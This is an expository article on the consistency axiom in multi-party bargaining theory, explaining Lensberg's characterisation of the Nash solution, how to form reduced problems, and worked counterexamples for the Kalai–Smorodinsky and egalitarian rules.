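# Consistency and the Nash bargaining solution when the number of parties varies

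## Bargaining among many parties and the Nash solution

Consistency is a condition on methods for sharing the gains from an agreement. It belongs to cooperative bargaining theory, the part of game theory that studies what a group will or should agree on when every member has a veto. A method is consistent if an agreement it picks for many parties is still the one it picks for those who remain after others have left with their shares fixed. Terje Lensberg (1985), in *Stability, Collective Choice and Separable Welfare*, proved that only the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains, satisfies this requirement and three milder ones. John Nash (1950) had derived the solution in a different way, and only for two people, in *The Bargaining Problem*. Arbitrators need a method of this kind to divide the profits of a joint venture or the costs of a public utility. Developers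 need one to merge the requirements of many stakeholders into one specification for an AI system, meaning a formal statement of what the system's behaviour must satisfy or optimise.

### The bargaining problem

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, analyzes a negotiation between the European Union and a country that wants to join it. They must agree on the tariff rate $t$, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will charge on imports from the Union during accession. If the talks fail, the old tariff stays and the candidate does not join. A bargaining problem consists of the possible agreements, the outcome without one, and a utility function for each party, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the party prefers. Suppose the Union's utility from accession at rate $t$ is $1-t$, the candidate's is $t$, and each gets 0 if the talks fail.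 The utility pairs from the possible agreements then form a straight line from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$.

From here on, the analyst uses only the points on the graph. Two negotiations that produce the same graph count as the same bargaining problem, however little else they have in common. Kıbrıs notes that critics have attacked the theory for this.

Let $P$ be a finite group of parties. A bargaining problem for $P$ consists of a set $S$ and a disagreement point. The set $S$ contains the utility vectors $x$, with one entry $x_i$ for each party $i$, that the parties can reach by unanimous agreement. The disagreement point is the utility vector that results if any party refuses to agree. The standard assumptions are that $S$ is compact and convex, that it allows free disposal, and that at least one point in it leaves every party better off than disagreement does.

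A compact set is bounded and contains its boundary. So there is a limit to how much anyone can gain from an agreement, and any continuous function of the utilities, such as their product, reaches a maximum in $S$.

Convexity means that $S$ contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, and the reason for assuming it is that the parties may use lotteries. Kıbrıs imagines a couple who cannot agree whether to spend Sunday in the park or at the movies. They can toss a coin. If each of them values the toss at the average of the two outings, the toss is a new point halfway between the two old ones, and biased coins supply the rest of the line. The averaging is a property of the kind of utility function that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in the 1940s, and that Nash took over from them:

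$$u(pA+(1-p)B)=p\,u(A)+(1-p)\,u(B),$$

where $pA+(1-p)B$ is the lottery that yields outcome $A$ with probability $p$ and outcome $B$ otherwise. Parties who cannot randomise, or cannot bind themselves to the result of a toss, may face a set with dents in it, and the results below do not carry over to such sets automatically.

Free disposal means that if the parties can reach $x$, they can also reach any $y$ with $0\le y_i\le x_i$ for every party, because they can discard some of their gains. They would rarely want to, but in the tariff example the assumption fills in the area under the line of agreements, so $S$ is the full triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$.

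Utilities of this kind have no natural unit or zero. A person's preferences over lotteries determine a utility function $u$ only up to a replacement of $u$ by $au+b$, with $a>0$, much as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The analyst can therefore choose $b$ so that each party's utility is zero at disagreement. Thomson (2020), in *Reconciling Consistency and Continuity*, describes this as a standard step with no loss of substance, given that the theory already requires solutions that do not depend on the choice of origin. The disagreement point is therefore the zero vector throughout, and a party's utility is its gain over disagreement. The unit, set by $a$, remains arbitrary, so the claim that one party gains twice as much as another has no meaning without a way to compare utilities across people.

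The model also assumes that everyone gets zero unless all parties agree, so no smaller group can achieve anything on its own. Lensberg's example is a number of firms that can carry out a joint venture only if all of them agree on how to share the profits. If two firms out of three could run a smaller version of the project, they could threaten to leave the third one out, and the set $S$ would not reflect that threat. With two parties the assumption adds no real restriction, since the only smaller group is one party by itself, and Lensberg presumes that this is why Nash stated his result for two. With more parties it is a substantive assumption, usually called pure bargaining. When it fails, game theorists use a separate theory of coalitions, with a feasible set for every subgroup.

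### The product of gains and Nash's four conditions

A rule is a function $F$ that picks one point $F(S)$ in $S$ for every bargaining problem $S$. (The literature often calls it a solution.) The Nash solution is the rule

$$N(S)=\arg\max_{x\in S}\ \prod_{i\in P}x_i .$$

Only one point in $S$ maximizes the product. If two different points tied for the largest product, the point halfway between them would have a larger product, and that point is in $S$ because $S$ is convex. In the tariff example, the product is $t(1-t)$, which is largest at $t=\tfrac12$, where each side gains $\tfrac12$.

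Nash's example has two people, Bill and Jack, who own nine small objects between them and have no money. Each object has a utility for each man, and the utility of a bundle is the sum over its objects. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, which have a higher sum (18 rather than 17) but a lower product (56).

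Changing the unit in which one party's utility is measured can change which bargain has the largest sum, but not which has the largest product. Measuring Jack's utilities in a unit one third the size triples all his numbers without changing his preferences. The sums are then 27 for Nash's bargain and 26 for the one in which Bill keeps the ball, so someone who maximises the sum changes the recommendation only because of the change of unit. The products are 180 and 168, in the same order as before.

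Nash derived the product from conditions on $F$. There are four of them.

Efficiency requires that $F(S)\ne x$ whenever $S$ contains a point $y\ne x$ with $y_i\ge x_i$ for all parties $i$. Nash's version was slightly weaker and excluded $x$ only when some point in $S$ is better for both people.

Symmetry requires that all parties receive the same utility, $F_i(S)=F_j(S)$ for all $i$ and $j$, whenever every exchange of their positions leaves $S$ unchanged. Nash interpreted this as equality of bargaining skill.

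Because utility has no natural unit, scale invariance requires that $F(aS)=aF(S)$ for all positive numbers $a_i$, where $aS$ is the set of vectors $(a_ix_i)$ with $x$ in $S$. When Kıbrıs doubles the Union's utility to $2(1-t)$, the solution moves from $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ to $(1,\tfrac12)$ and the tariff stays at one half. The condition does not cover changes in preferences. If the candidate becomes risk averse, with utility $\sqrt t$, the product $(1-t)\sqrt t$ peaks at $t=\tfrac13$, so the candidate gets a lower tariff. In general, a party does better under the Nash solution the more its opponent dislikes risk.

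Contraction independence, often called independence of irrelevant alternatives, is the most disputed of the four axioms. It requires that if $T$ is a smaller problem inside $S$, and $F(S)$ lies in $T$, then $F(T)=F(S)$. Nash defended it by supposing that two rational people consider some bargain fair when all of $S$ is open to them. They should then be willing to agree not to consider bargains outside a smaller set that still contains the fair one. This agreement leaves them facing the smaller problem with the same solution.

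For any fixed number of parties, only the Nash solution satisfies all four conditions. Vartiainen (2012), in *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program*, gives a short proof for $n$ parties. Let $F$ satisfy the conditions, and choose the parties' units so that $N(S)=(1,\dots,1)$. Then no point of $S$ has coordinates that sum to more than $n$. Suppose some $y$ in $S$ did. By convexity, $S$ would contain the line from $(1,\dots,1)$ to $y$, and the product of the coordinates would initially rise along that line at the rate $\sum_i (y_i-1)>0$. So $S$ would contain a point with a product above 1, which is impossible because $(1,\dots,1)$ maximizes the product.

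It follows that $S$ is contained in the problem $\Delta=\{x\ge 0:\sum_i x_i\le n\}$. This problem is symmetric, and its only efficient point with equal coordinates is $(1,\dots,1)$, so efficiency and symmetry give $F(\Delta)=(1,\dots,1)$. Since that point belongs to $S$, contraction independence gives $F(S)=(1,\dots,1)=N(S)$, and scale invariance carries the result back to the original units. The step from $\Delta$ to $S$ relies only on contraction independence, so this argument for the Nash product fails without that condition.

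### A rule for every group

So far the group of parties has been fixed. Now suppose there is a pool of potential parties, which Lensberg takes to be the natural numbers $1,2,3,\dots$, so that another party is always available. For every finite group $P$ from the pool, let $\Sigma^P$ be the class of bargaining problems for that group, consisting of all sets that meet the assumptions above. A rule must now select an outcome for every problem in every class. In *Axiomatic theory of bargaining with a variable population*, Thomson (2009) writes that much of this work is motivated by the economic question of how to divide a fixed bundle of goods fairly when the number of people varies.

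A problem for a smaller group, such as $\{1,2\}$, is a separate occasion on which only those parties bargain, and the rule must give an outcome for it too. Including these problems does not allow coalitions to act. When parties 1, 2 and 3 bargain, parties 1 and 2 still cannot break away and do something by themselves.

In this setting Lensberg strengthens symmetry to anonymity, which means that the outcome doesn't depend on the parties' names. For any two groups $P$ and $P'$ of the same size, and any one-to-one relabelling $\gamma$ of the members of $P$ as members of $P'$, anonymity requires $F(\gamma(S))=\gamma(F(S))$. If parties 5 and 9 face a problem of the same shape as one that parties 1 and 2 faced, they get the same gains as parties 1 and 2 did.

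Anonymity links a rule's solutions for groups of equal size, but neither it nor efficiency nor scale invariance links the solutions for groups of two and three. Without contraction independence, a rule can therefore treat groups of different sizes quite differently. For example, a rule could maximise the product of gains in every group except pairs. For pairs, it could use the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which picks the highest feasible point at which gains are proportional to each party's best possible gain. The combined rule is efficient, anonymous and scale invariant.

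In the tariff negotiation with the risk-averse candidate, the patchwork rule uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution because there are two parties. Each side's best possible gain is 1, so the rule equalises their gains. This means $1-t=\sqrt t$, which gives a tariff of about 0.38. Now suppose the treaty also needs the signature of a neighbouring state that gains 1 from accession whatever the tariff. With three parties, the patchwork rule maximises $(1-t)\sqrt t\times 1$, which gives a tariff of one third. Adding the neighbour therefore lowers the tariff by about five percentage points, to the candidate's disadvantage, even though the neighbour has no stake in it. If the neighbour's gain were settled first and the other two then applied the rule between themselves, they would abandon the agreed tariff of one third and return to 0.38.

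For a bargaining rule to apply one principle of division to groups of different sizes, some condition must link the sizes, and the choice of condition affects which rule results. Thomson (1983), in *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population*, considered a newcomer who must be supported from resources that have not grown, and required everyone already present to contribute. Together with efficiency, anonymity, scale invariance and continuity (similar problems have similar outcomes), that requirement singles out the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule for groups of every size. Lensberg considered parties who leave with their shares, and arrived at the Nash solution. The case for maximizing the product of gains therefore rests on consistency in particular, not just on letting the population vary.

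### How the theory developed

After Nash's two-person paper of 1950, John Harsanyi took the next step in 1959 by proposing a way to reduce a bargaining problem with many parties to problems with two. He argued that an agreement can last only if no pair wants to redistribute gains between themselves while everyone else's gains stay constant. He showed that if pairs use the Nash solution, larger groups must use it as well. Thomson's 1983 paper supplied the explicit model with a pool of parties and a rule for all groups. Lensberg had begun his work in the spring of 1981, as a student in Thomson's course at Harvard. His 1985 dissertation combined Harsanyi's idea with Thomson's model, without assuming anything about how pairs bargain.

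Two journal articles followed. Lensberg (1987), in *Stability and Collective Rationality*, studied which solutions are possible when the only requirements are efficiency, continuity and consistency for pairs. *The Stability of the Nash Solution*, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 1988, dealt with the Nash solution itself. "Stability" was Lensberg's word for what most authors now call consistency. Thomson and Lensberg (1989) then brought the subject together in a book, *The Axiomatic Theory of Bargaining with a Variable Population*, which gives new characterisations of the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and the egalitarian rule. The egalitarian rule picks the highest feasible point at which all gains are equal.

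## Forming the reduced problem and testing a rule

The patchwork rule failed a small test of consistency when the accession treaty needed a third signature. Anyone can run the test on any rule and any bargaining problem:

1. Apply the rule to the full problem and write down the agreement.
2. Choose who leaves. At least one party must stay.
3. Hold each departed party at the utility the agreement gave it.
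4. Take the slice of the feasible set that remains, meaning every combination of gains that the remaining parties can reach while the departed parties keep theirs.
5. Apply the rule to the slice.
6. Compare the result with what the agreement gave the remaining parties.

Consistency requires a match for every problem and every choice of who leaves, so one mismatch shows that a rule is inconsistent. Matches on examples don't prove that a rule is consistent, because an inconsistent rule can still match on many of them.

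### The formal definition

Let $Q$ be the full group, $T$ its bargaining problem and $x$ a point in $T$. Let $P$ be the parties who stay, and $Q\setminus P$ those who leave. Write $x_P$ for the entries of $x$ that belong to the parties in $P$, and $x_{Q\setminus P}$ for the others. The reduced problem is the set

$$r_P^x(T)=\{\,y\in\mathbb{R}^P_+ : (y,\,x_{Q\setminus P})\in T\,\}.$$

So $y$ is in the reduced problem if $T$ contains the point at which the remaining parties get $y$ and the departed parties get what $x$ gave them. Thomson (2011), in *Consistency and its converse*, describes this geometrically. With three parties, $T$ is a solid, and the reduced problem is its cross-section in the plane through $x$ parallel to the axes of the two parties who stay.

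The slice is the same whether the departed parties must get exactly their agreed utilities or at least those utilities. If the remaining parties can have $y$ while the departed ones get more than agreed, the departed ones can discard the excess by free disposal, so $y$ is also in the slice when they must get exactly the agreed amounts.

The slice inherits most of the properties that a bargaining problem must have. It is convex because $T$ is. If $y$ and $y'$ are both in the slice, then $T$ contains $(y,x_{Q\setminus P})$ and $(y',x_{Q\setminus P})$, and so it contains the segment between them. The departed parties' gains are constant along this segment, so the segment from $y$ to $y'$ lies in the slice. Compactness and free disposal carry over just as easily.

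The exception is the requirement that some point leave every party better off than disagreement does. Suppose a rule gives one party the most it can get, and this uses up everything there is to share. When that party leaves, the slice for the others is the single point at which they all get zero. In other cases the slice shrinks to a line segment along which only one party can gain, as *Reconciling Consistency and Continuity* points out. Lensberg therefore added the proviso that the condition applies only if the slice contains a point at which every remaining party gains. Harsanyi's earlier version had left this implicit.

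With the proviso, the definition is as follows. A rule $F$ is consistent if, for every group $Q$, every smaller group $P$ inside it and every problem $T$ in $\Sigma^Q$,

$$F\big(r_P^x(T)\big)=x_P \quad\text{where } x=F(T),$$

whenever $r_P^x(T)$ belongs to $\Sigma^P$. Pairwise consistency is the same condition restricted to groups $P$ of two.

Thomson mentions a stronger definition, which also requires the reduced problem always to be a proper bargaining problem. The choice of definition doesn't matter for the three rules tested below, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules. They give every party a positive gain in every problem, and the agreed gains $x_P$ are a point in the slice, so the proviso never exempts these rules from the test.

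Serrano and Shimomura, in *Beyond Nash Bargaining Theory*, compare a rule to a court. Suppose the court awards utilities to three parties, the third is content, and the other two appeal. They accept that the third party keeps its award and ask for a new ruling on what is left. If the court is consistent, it gives those two the same utilities as before.

### A worked example

Three parties can reach any gains that satisfy

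$$x_1+x_2+2x_3\le 6,\qquad x_1\le 3 .$$

Suppose three parties share six units of a resource. Parties 1 and 2 need one unit for each unit of gain, party 3 needs two, and party 1 cannot use more than three units.

The Nash solution maximises $x_1x_2x_3$. If $x_1$, $x_2$ and $2x_3$ sum to 6, their product is largest when they are equal, so each is 2 and the gains are $(2,2,1)$. Party 1's limit of 3 does not bind.

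Now let party 3 leave with its gain of 1. That uses two of the six units, so parties 1 and 2 face

$$x_1+x_2\le 4,\qquad x_1\le 3 .$$

The product $x_1x_2$ is largest at $(2,2)$, which is what the two parties had before. If party 2 leaves with 2, parties 1 and 3 face $x_1+2x_3\le 4$ with $x_1\le 3$, and the product $x_1x_3$ is largest at $x_1=2$, $x_3=1$. If party 1 leaves with 2, parties 2 and 3 face $x_2+2x_3\le 4$, and the product $x_2x_3$ is largest at $x_2=2$, $x_3=1$. In all three cases, the remaining parties get the same amounts as before.

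The test also covers the cases in which two parties leave and one stays. If parties 2 and 3 leave with gains of 2 and 1, they take four of the six units, and party 1 can have at most 2, its agreed gain. An efficient rule always passes in these cases if it gives a lone party the most it can get, because if the last party could have more while the others kept their gains, the original agreement would have been inefficient.

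### Why the Nash solution always passes

The match in the example is no accident of the numbers. Lensberg gives a short proof that covers every problem. Let $z=N(T)$ be the Nash solution for the full group, and let $S=r_P^z(T)$ be the slice for the parties who stay. Take any $y$ in $S$. Then $(y,z_{Q\setminus P})$ is in $T$, and since $z$ has the largest product in $T$,

$$\prod_{i\in P}y_i\ \prod_{j\in Q\setminus P}z_j\ \le\ \prod_{i\in P}z_i\ \prod_{j\in Q\setminus P}z_j .$$

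The departed parties' gains appear on both sides as the same factor. That factor is positive, because $T$ contains a point at which everyone gains, and so the largest product is above zero. Dividing by it leaves

$$\prod_{i\in P}y_i\ \le\ \prod_{i\in P}z_i .$$

So no point in the slice has a larger product than $z_P$. Only one point in $S$ can have the largest product, hence $N(S)=z_P$.

In the example, fixing party 2's gain at 2 turns the product $x_1x_2x_3$ into $2x_1x_3$. Maximising $2x_1x_3$ is the same as maximising $x_1x_3$, and this holds for any positive constant in place of 2. The proof uses only the fact that the departed parties' contribution to the product separates from everyone else's. The same cancellation would work if parties had different weights and the rule maximised $x_1^{a}x_2^{b}x_3^{c}$ with fixed positive exponents. Passing the test is therefore not enough to single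 out the Nash solution, and Lensberg's theorem needs its other three conditions to do so.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule

This rule starts from the most each party could gain if the others gained nothing. In the worked example, these maximum gains are 3 for party 1 (its limit), 6 for party 2 and 3 for party 3. The rule picks the highest feasible point of the form $(3k,6k,3k)$. Substituting into the resource constraint gives $3k+6k+6k=6$, so $k=0.4$ and the gains are $(1.2,\,2.4,\,1.2)$.

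When party 3 leaves with a gain of 1.2, it takes 2.4 units of the resource, and parties 1 and 2 share the remaining 3.6. Party 2's best possible gain falls from 6 to 3.6. Party 1's is still 3, because 3.6 units are more than it can use. The rule now picks the highest point of the form $(3k,3.6k)$, which is about $(1.64,\,1.96)$. Party 1 gets more than the 1.2 it had agreed to and party 2 gets less than its 2.4, so the rule fails the consistency test.

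The result depends on who leaves:

| Who leaves, with what gain | What the others can reach | Their best possible gains | What the rule gives them | What they had agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1, with 1.2 | $x_2+2x_3\le 4.8$ | 4.8 and 2.4 | 2.4 and 1.2 | 2.4 and 1.2 |
| Party 2, with 2.4 | $x_1+2x_3\le 3.6$, $x_1\le 3$ | 3 and 1.8 | 1.64 and 0.98 | 1.2 and 1.2 |
| Party 3, with 1.2 | $x_1+x_2\le 3.6$, $x_1\le 3$ | 3 and 3.6 | 1.64 and 1.96 | 1.2 and 2.4 |

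When party 1 leaves, the best possible gains of parties 2 and 3 both fall by a fifth, so their ratio stays at two to one and the rule divides the gains between them as before. Someone who tested only this pair would conclude that the rule is consistent. In the other two cases, party 1 stays. Its best possible gain remains at 3 while its partner's falls by 40 per cent, so the ratio shifts in party 1's favour.

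The rule fails here only because of the limit on party 1's gain. Without the limit, the best possible gains would be 6, 6 and 3, and the rule would pick $(2,2,1)$, the same point as the Nash solution. Every departure would reduce the remaining parties' best possible gains in equal proportion, so the rule would pass the test on this problem. Yet none of the agreements gives party 1 a gain close to the limit of 3. Party 1 gets 1.2 with the limit and 2 without it.

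Serrano and Shimomura draw the distinction that explains this, between local and global features of the problem. The Nash solution depends on a local feature, the rate at which parties can trade gains at the agreement. At the Nash point, if one party gives up one per cent of its gain, any other party's gain can rise by one per cent. In the example, party 1 can give up 0.02 of its 2, which frees enough of the resource to raise party 3 from 1 to 1.01. This relationship holds exactly where the boundary is smooth. A slice through the agreement doesn't change the rate at which the remaining parties can trade gains there. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule depends on global features, the far ends of the feasible set, which a slice cuts off.

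If the rule still used the original best gains of 3 and 6 after party 3 has left, it would select the agreed point $(1.2,2.4)$, which is the highest point in the slice with coordinates proportional to those gains. But a rule in this theory depends only on the feasible set and the disagreement point, and the original best gains can't be recovered from the slice. Keeping them amounts to a different definition of the reduced problem.

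### The egalitarian rule

The egalitarian rule passes on the worked example. Equal gains of $k$ use $4k$ units, so each party gains 1.5. If party 3 leaves with 1.5, the other two share three units and still gain 1.5 each. The remaining parties also keep their gains of 1.5 if party 1 or party 2 leaves instead.

Lensberg shows the failure on a different problem, a box in which party 1 can gain at most 1, party 2 at most 2 and party 3 at most 3, with no trade-off between them:

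$$x_1\le 1,\qquad x_2\le 2,\qquad x_3\le 3 .$$

The highest point with equal gains is $(1,1,1)$, since party 1 cannot gain more than 1. If party 1 leaves with its gain fixed at 1, parties 2 and 3 face the box $x_2\le 2$, $x_3\le 3$, where the highest equal point is $(2,2)$. They had agreed on $(1,1)$, so the rule fails consistency. If party 2 or party 3 leaves instead, party 1 still limits equal gains to 1, and the results match.

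The agreement $(1,1,1)$ was also inefficient, because parties 2 and 3 could both have gained more at no cost to party 1. Thomson notes that the egalitarian rule is consistent on the class of problems where its outcomes are efficient. To see why, suppose the rule gives everyone $e$ in the full problem but gives each remaining party a larger amount $f$ in a slice. Then the full problem contains a point where the remaining parties get $f$ and the departed ones still get $e$, so giving everyone $e$ was inefficient.

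A very slight trade-off is enough to change the verdict. Replace party 1's limit in the box by

$$x_1+0.01\,(x_2+x_3)\le 1.02 .$$

The new problem is almost the same shape as the box, and the egalitarian rule again gives $(1,1,1)$. This outcome is now efficient, because any gain for party 2 or 3 reduces party 1's gain by a hundredth as much. With party 1 held at 1, the others can reach only $x_2+x_3\le 2$, and the rule gives them $(1,1)$, as in the three-party agreement. So a trade-off too small to measure can determine whether the egalitarian rule passes. The leximin rule, which raises the next smallest gain once the smallest cannot be raised further, picks $(1,2,3)$ on the original box and passes there.

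The box also shows that contraction independence does not imply consistency. The egalitarian rule satisfies contraction independence, because removing other alternatives leaves the highest equal point unchanged as long as that point remains available, but the rule fails the consistency test. *Stability and the Nash solution* (1989), a chapter in Thomson and Lensberg's book, describes how the two conditions play very similar roles in deriving the Nash solution but differ in normative significance.

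### Mistakes in forming the reduced problem

Several errors give a wrong verdict even when the arithmetic is right. The commonest is to project the feasible set when one should slice it. The projection of $T$ onto parties 1 and 2 contains every pair of gains they could have for some value of party 3's gain, including zero. In the worked example that is

$$x_1+x_2\le 6,\qquad x_1\le 3,$$

and the Nash solution of this set is $(3,3)$. Compared with the agreed $(2,2)$ it looks as if the Nash solution had failed. But gains of 3 and 3 use all six units of the resource and leave nothing for party 3, whose gain of 1 was supposed to be safe.

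The terminology makes the error easy to make. Vartiainen calls the reduced problem a "projection", but his formula holds the departed parties at their agreed utilities, which gives a slice of the feasible set. Lensberg uses "projection" correctly for $x_P$, because the agreement is a single point and dropping the departed parties' entries gives $x_P$.

Another error is to move the disagreement point. If parties 1 and 2 fail to agree after party 3 has left, each gets zero, as in the original problem. If the agreed gains $(2,2)$ were treated as the disagreement point, on the grounds that the parties already have them, the slice would contain no point at which both gain. The proviso would then exempt the case, and no efficient rule would be tested.

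A subtler version of this mistake gives one party a fallback that it doesn't have. Suppose an analyst thinks party 1 could secure a gain of 1 by dealing with the departed party 3 directly. The Nash solution would then maximise $(x_1-1)x_2$ subject to $x_1+x_2\le 4$, which gives $(2.5,1.5)$, and the rule would again wrongly appear to fail the test. In pure bargaining, the disagreement point stays the same when parties leave. Adjusting the fallback is correct in games where coalitions have power. There, Serrano and Shimomura set each remaining party's fallback to the best it can achieve by cooperating with departed parties while giving them their agreed utilities.

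In this theory, departing parties leave with a guaranteed utility. The last error is to treat them as leaving with physical goods, as people do in ordinary life, which can produce a different feasible set. Thomson observes that when departing parties take physical goods, the options of those who remain are typically only a part of the slice.

Suppose three parties divide two crates of apples and four crates of bananas, and can split the crates as finely as they like. Party 1 values only apples, party 2 values only bananas, and party 3 values both equally. Each party gains one unit of utility per crate of what it values. The feasible gains are

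$$x_1\le 2,\qquad x_2\le 4,\qquad x_1+x_2+x_3\le 6 .$$

The best possible gains are 2, 4 and 6, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives $(1,2,3)$. To carry this out, party 1 gets one crate of apples, party 2 gets two crates of bananas, and party 3 gets the rest, one crate of apples and two of bananas.

If party 3 leaves with those three crates, the others have one crate of apples and two of bananas between them. Their feasible set is the box $x_1\le 1$, $x_2\le 2$. They have nothing to trade, and the rule gives $(1,2)$, so it appears to pass the consistency test.

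If only party 3's utility is fixed at 3, the contents of its crates are still open. It would be just as happy with three crates of bananas, which would free the second crate of apples for party 1 and leave party 2 with one crate of bananas. So parties 1 and 2 can reach $(2,1)$, which was impossible before. Their feasible set is now

$$x_1+x_2\le 3,\qquad x_1\le 2,$$

with best possible gains of 2 and 3, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives $(1.2,1.8)$. The rule fails the correct test, and letting party 3 leave with goods had hidden the failure.

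The Nash solution is consistent under both ways of forming the reduced problem. When parties leave with goods, the set of gains that remains lies inside the slice and contains the agreed gains, so by contraction independence it has the same Nash solution as the slice. When there is only one good, the two reduced problems are the same. In Lensberg's example, a bricklayer, a carpenter and a painter build a house for a fixed sum and let an arbiter divide the money. The bricklayer does his part, collects his money and leaves. If each of them cares only about how much money he gets, fixing the bricklayer's utility leaves exactly the same amount for the other two as fixing his pay.

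Assuming that departing parties take their goods with them is sensible in a theory that keeps track of goods. Thomson uses this as the standard reduction for fair division of a bundle of commodities, because the remaining parties then face the same kind of problem with a smaller bundle. If the departed parties kept only their level of welfare, the remaining parties would no longer be dividing a fixed bundle. Bargaining theory works with sets of utilities, and a utility vector such as $(1,2,3)$ doesn't show who holds which goods. The slice is the reduction that can be computed from the utilities alone, and it is the one to which Lensberg's theorem applies.

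## Checking an agreement pair by pair

Pairs are the smallest groups that can still bargain after others leave. Harsanyi's condition concerns only pairs, and it says that no pair should want to redivide its gains. He assumed that any two parties would settle on the Nash solution of their slice. If that solution gave one of them more than the tentative agreement did, that party would hold out for the difference. So an agreement passes the check for a pair if the Nash solution of the pair's slice gives both parties what they already have.

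Pairwise consistency is the same check, but it uses the rule's own two-party solution instead of Nash's. Lensberg saw no reason why a dissatisfied party should challenge only one other party at a time, and so extended the condition to remaining groups of any size.

Harsanyi's theorem states that if a rule $F$ is continuous, pairwise consistent and equal to the Nash solution on every two-party problem, then $F(T)=N(T)$ for every problem $T$ with any number of parties. Lensberg points out that Harsanyi's proof used continuity without stating it. Because the theorem assumes the Nash solution for pairs, it doesn't require separate assumptions of anonymity and scale invariance, or parties from outside the group.

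### Why pairs suffice on a smooth boundary

Let $x$ be an efficient agreement at which everyone gains, and suppose that the boundary of $T$ is smooth there, so that it has a single tangent plane. Let $p$ be the normal to that plane, the vector perpendicular to it, and suppose all its entries are positive. Since $T$ is convex, it lies on one side of the plane:

$$\sum_i p_iy_i\le\sum_i p_ix_i\quad\text{for every } y \text{ in } T.$$

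In the earlier example with $x_1+x_2+2x_3\le 6$, the normal is $p=(1,1,2)$. Party $i$ needs $p_i$ units of the resource for each unit of gain, so it uses $p_ix_i$ units in total.

Now take the slice for parties $i$ and $j$. Its tangent line at the agreement is $p_iy_i+p_jy_j=p_ix_i+p_jx_j$. Along this line, $p_iy_i$ and $p_jy_j$ have a fixed sum, so their product is largest when they are equal. The product $y_iy_j$ is the same thing divided by the constant $p_ip_j$, so it peaks at the same point. The slice lies on or below the line and touches it smoothly at the agreement. The pair therefore passes exactly when

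$$p_ix_i=p_jx_j .$$

Serrano and Shimomura use this equation, for every pair, to extend the Nash solution beyond convex problems.

If every pair passes, all the numbers $p_ix_i$ equal some common value $c$. For any $y$ in $T$, the $n$ numbers $p_iy_i$ then sum to at most $nc$. Non-negative numbers with that sum have a product of at most $c^n$, so

$$\prod_i p_iy_i\ \le\ c^n=\prod_i p_ix_i .$$

Cancelling the $p_i$ shows that no point of $T$ has a larger product of gains than $x$. Hence $x=N(T)$.

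In the example, each party uses two units of the resource at the Nash solution $(2,2,1)$. At the Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement $(1.2,2.4,1.2)$, the parties use 1.2, 2.4 and 2.4 units. Parties 2 and 3 have no reason to redivide, but party 1 would gain from redividing with either of them.

Lensberg sets out a two-step proof of Harsanyi's theorem. The first step covers problems $T$ whose boundary is smooth and on which any party can give up some of its gain to raise anyone else's. An inefficient agreement fails a pairwise check because any two parties could both do better. An agreement that leaves someone with nothing also fails, because the Nash solution for that party and one with a positive gain would give both a positive gain. Only $N(T)$ passes every check, so $F(T) = N(T)$. The second step extends this to every other problem, each of which is the limit of a sequence of these smooth ones.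 Since $F$ and $N$ are both continuous, they agree on the limit too.

Convexity matters as much as smoothness. Serrano and Shimomura describe two people splitting two dollars, each with a utility equal to their share up to one dollar and rising four times as fast beyond it. Without lotteries, three agreements meet their extended version of the pair condition, with utilities $(1,1)$, $(2.5,0.625)$ and $(0.625,2.5)$. The product of utilities is 1 at the equal split and about 1.56 at the other two. The condition identifies points where the product is locally largest or smallest, but doesn't distinguish between them when the set of possible utilities is not convex.

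### A kink where every pair passes

Lensberg has a three-party example in which pair checks approve the wrong agreement. Its feasible set consists of the points $(1,1,1)$ and $(1.5,1.5,0)$, the segment between them, and everything that free disposal adds. In inequalities, it is

$$2x_1+x_3\le 3,\qquad 2x_2+x_3\le 3,\qquad x_3\le 1 .$$

Party 3 could be a workshop, with parties 1 and 2 as its neighbours. For every unit the workshop gains, each neighbour loses half a unit because of the noise. The efficient agreements are the points $(a,a,3-2a)$ with $a$ between 1 and 1.5.

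Consider $(1.25,1.25,0.5)$. With the workshop held at 0.5, each neighbour can have up to 1.25 whatever the other does, so the Nash solution of their slice is $(1.25,1.25)$. With neighbour 2 held at 1.25, the workshop and neighbour 1 face

$$2x_1+x_3\le 3,\qquad x_3\le 0.5 .$$

Along the sloping edge, the product $x_1x_3$ would keep rising until $x_3=1.5$, but the workshop's gain can't exceed 0.5, so the best point is the one they already have, $x_1=1.25$, $x_3=0.5$. The check for neighbour 2 and the workshop is the same. All three pairs pass, yet the product of the three gains is 0.78, compared with 1 at $(1,1,1)$.

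The better agreement requires both neighbours to give something up at the same time. If only neighbour 1 accepts more noise, the workshop still can't make more, because neighbour 2 is guaranteed 1.25.

The same calculation works at every point on the segment except its second end, $(1.5,1.5,0)$. There, the slices for the pairs that include the workshop contain no point at which both parties gain, so the proviso exempts those pairs from the check. Only $(1,1,1)$ maximises the product, but $(1.49,1.49,0.02)$ also passes every pair check, with the workshop almost closed and a product of about 0.04.

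The smooth-boundary proof needs a single normal $p$ that makes all three products $p_ix_i$ equal. It breaks down at a kink because a kink has many supporting planes (planes that touch $T$ at the agreement and leave all of $T$ on one side), so each pair can pass with a different normal. At $(1.25,1.25,0.5)$, the two neighbours pass with $(1,1,1)$. Neighbour 1 and the workshop pass with $(2,8,5)$, since $2\times1.25=5\times0.5$, and neighbour 2 and the workshop pass with $(8,2,5)$. No supporting plane at this point has a normal that makes all three products equal.

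Rounding off the kink slightly doesn't help much in practice. Only the Nash solution passes exactly on the rounded set, but agreements near the old segment fail by such tiny amounts that a check with imprecise utilities would approve them. Checking larger groups doesn't help either. If a third neighbour suffers from the noise in the same way, any group that includes the workshop but not everyone leaves out at least one neighbour, whose guaranteed gain still limits the noise. Every efficient agreement at which everyone gains then passes the checks for every pair and every group of three.

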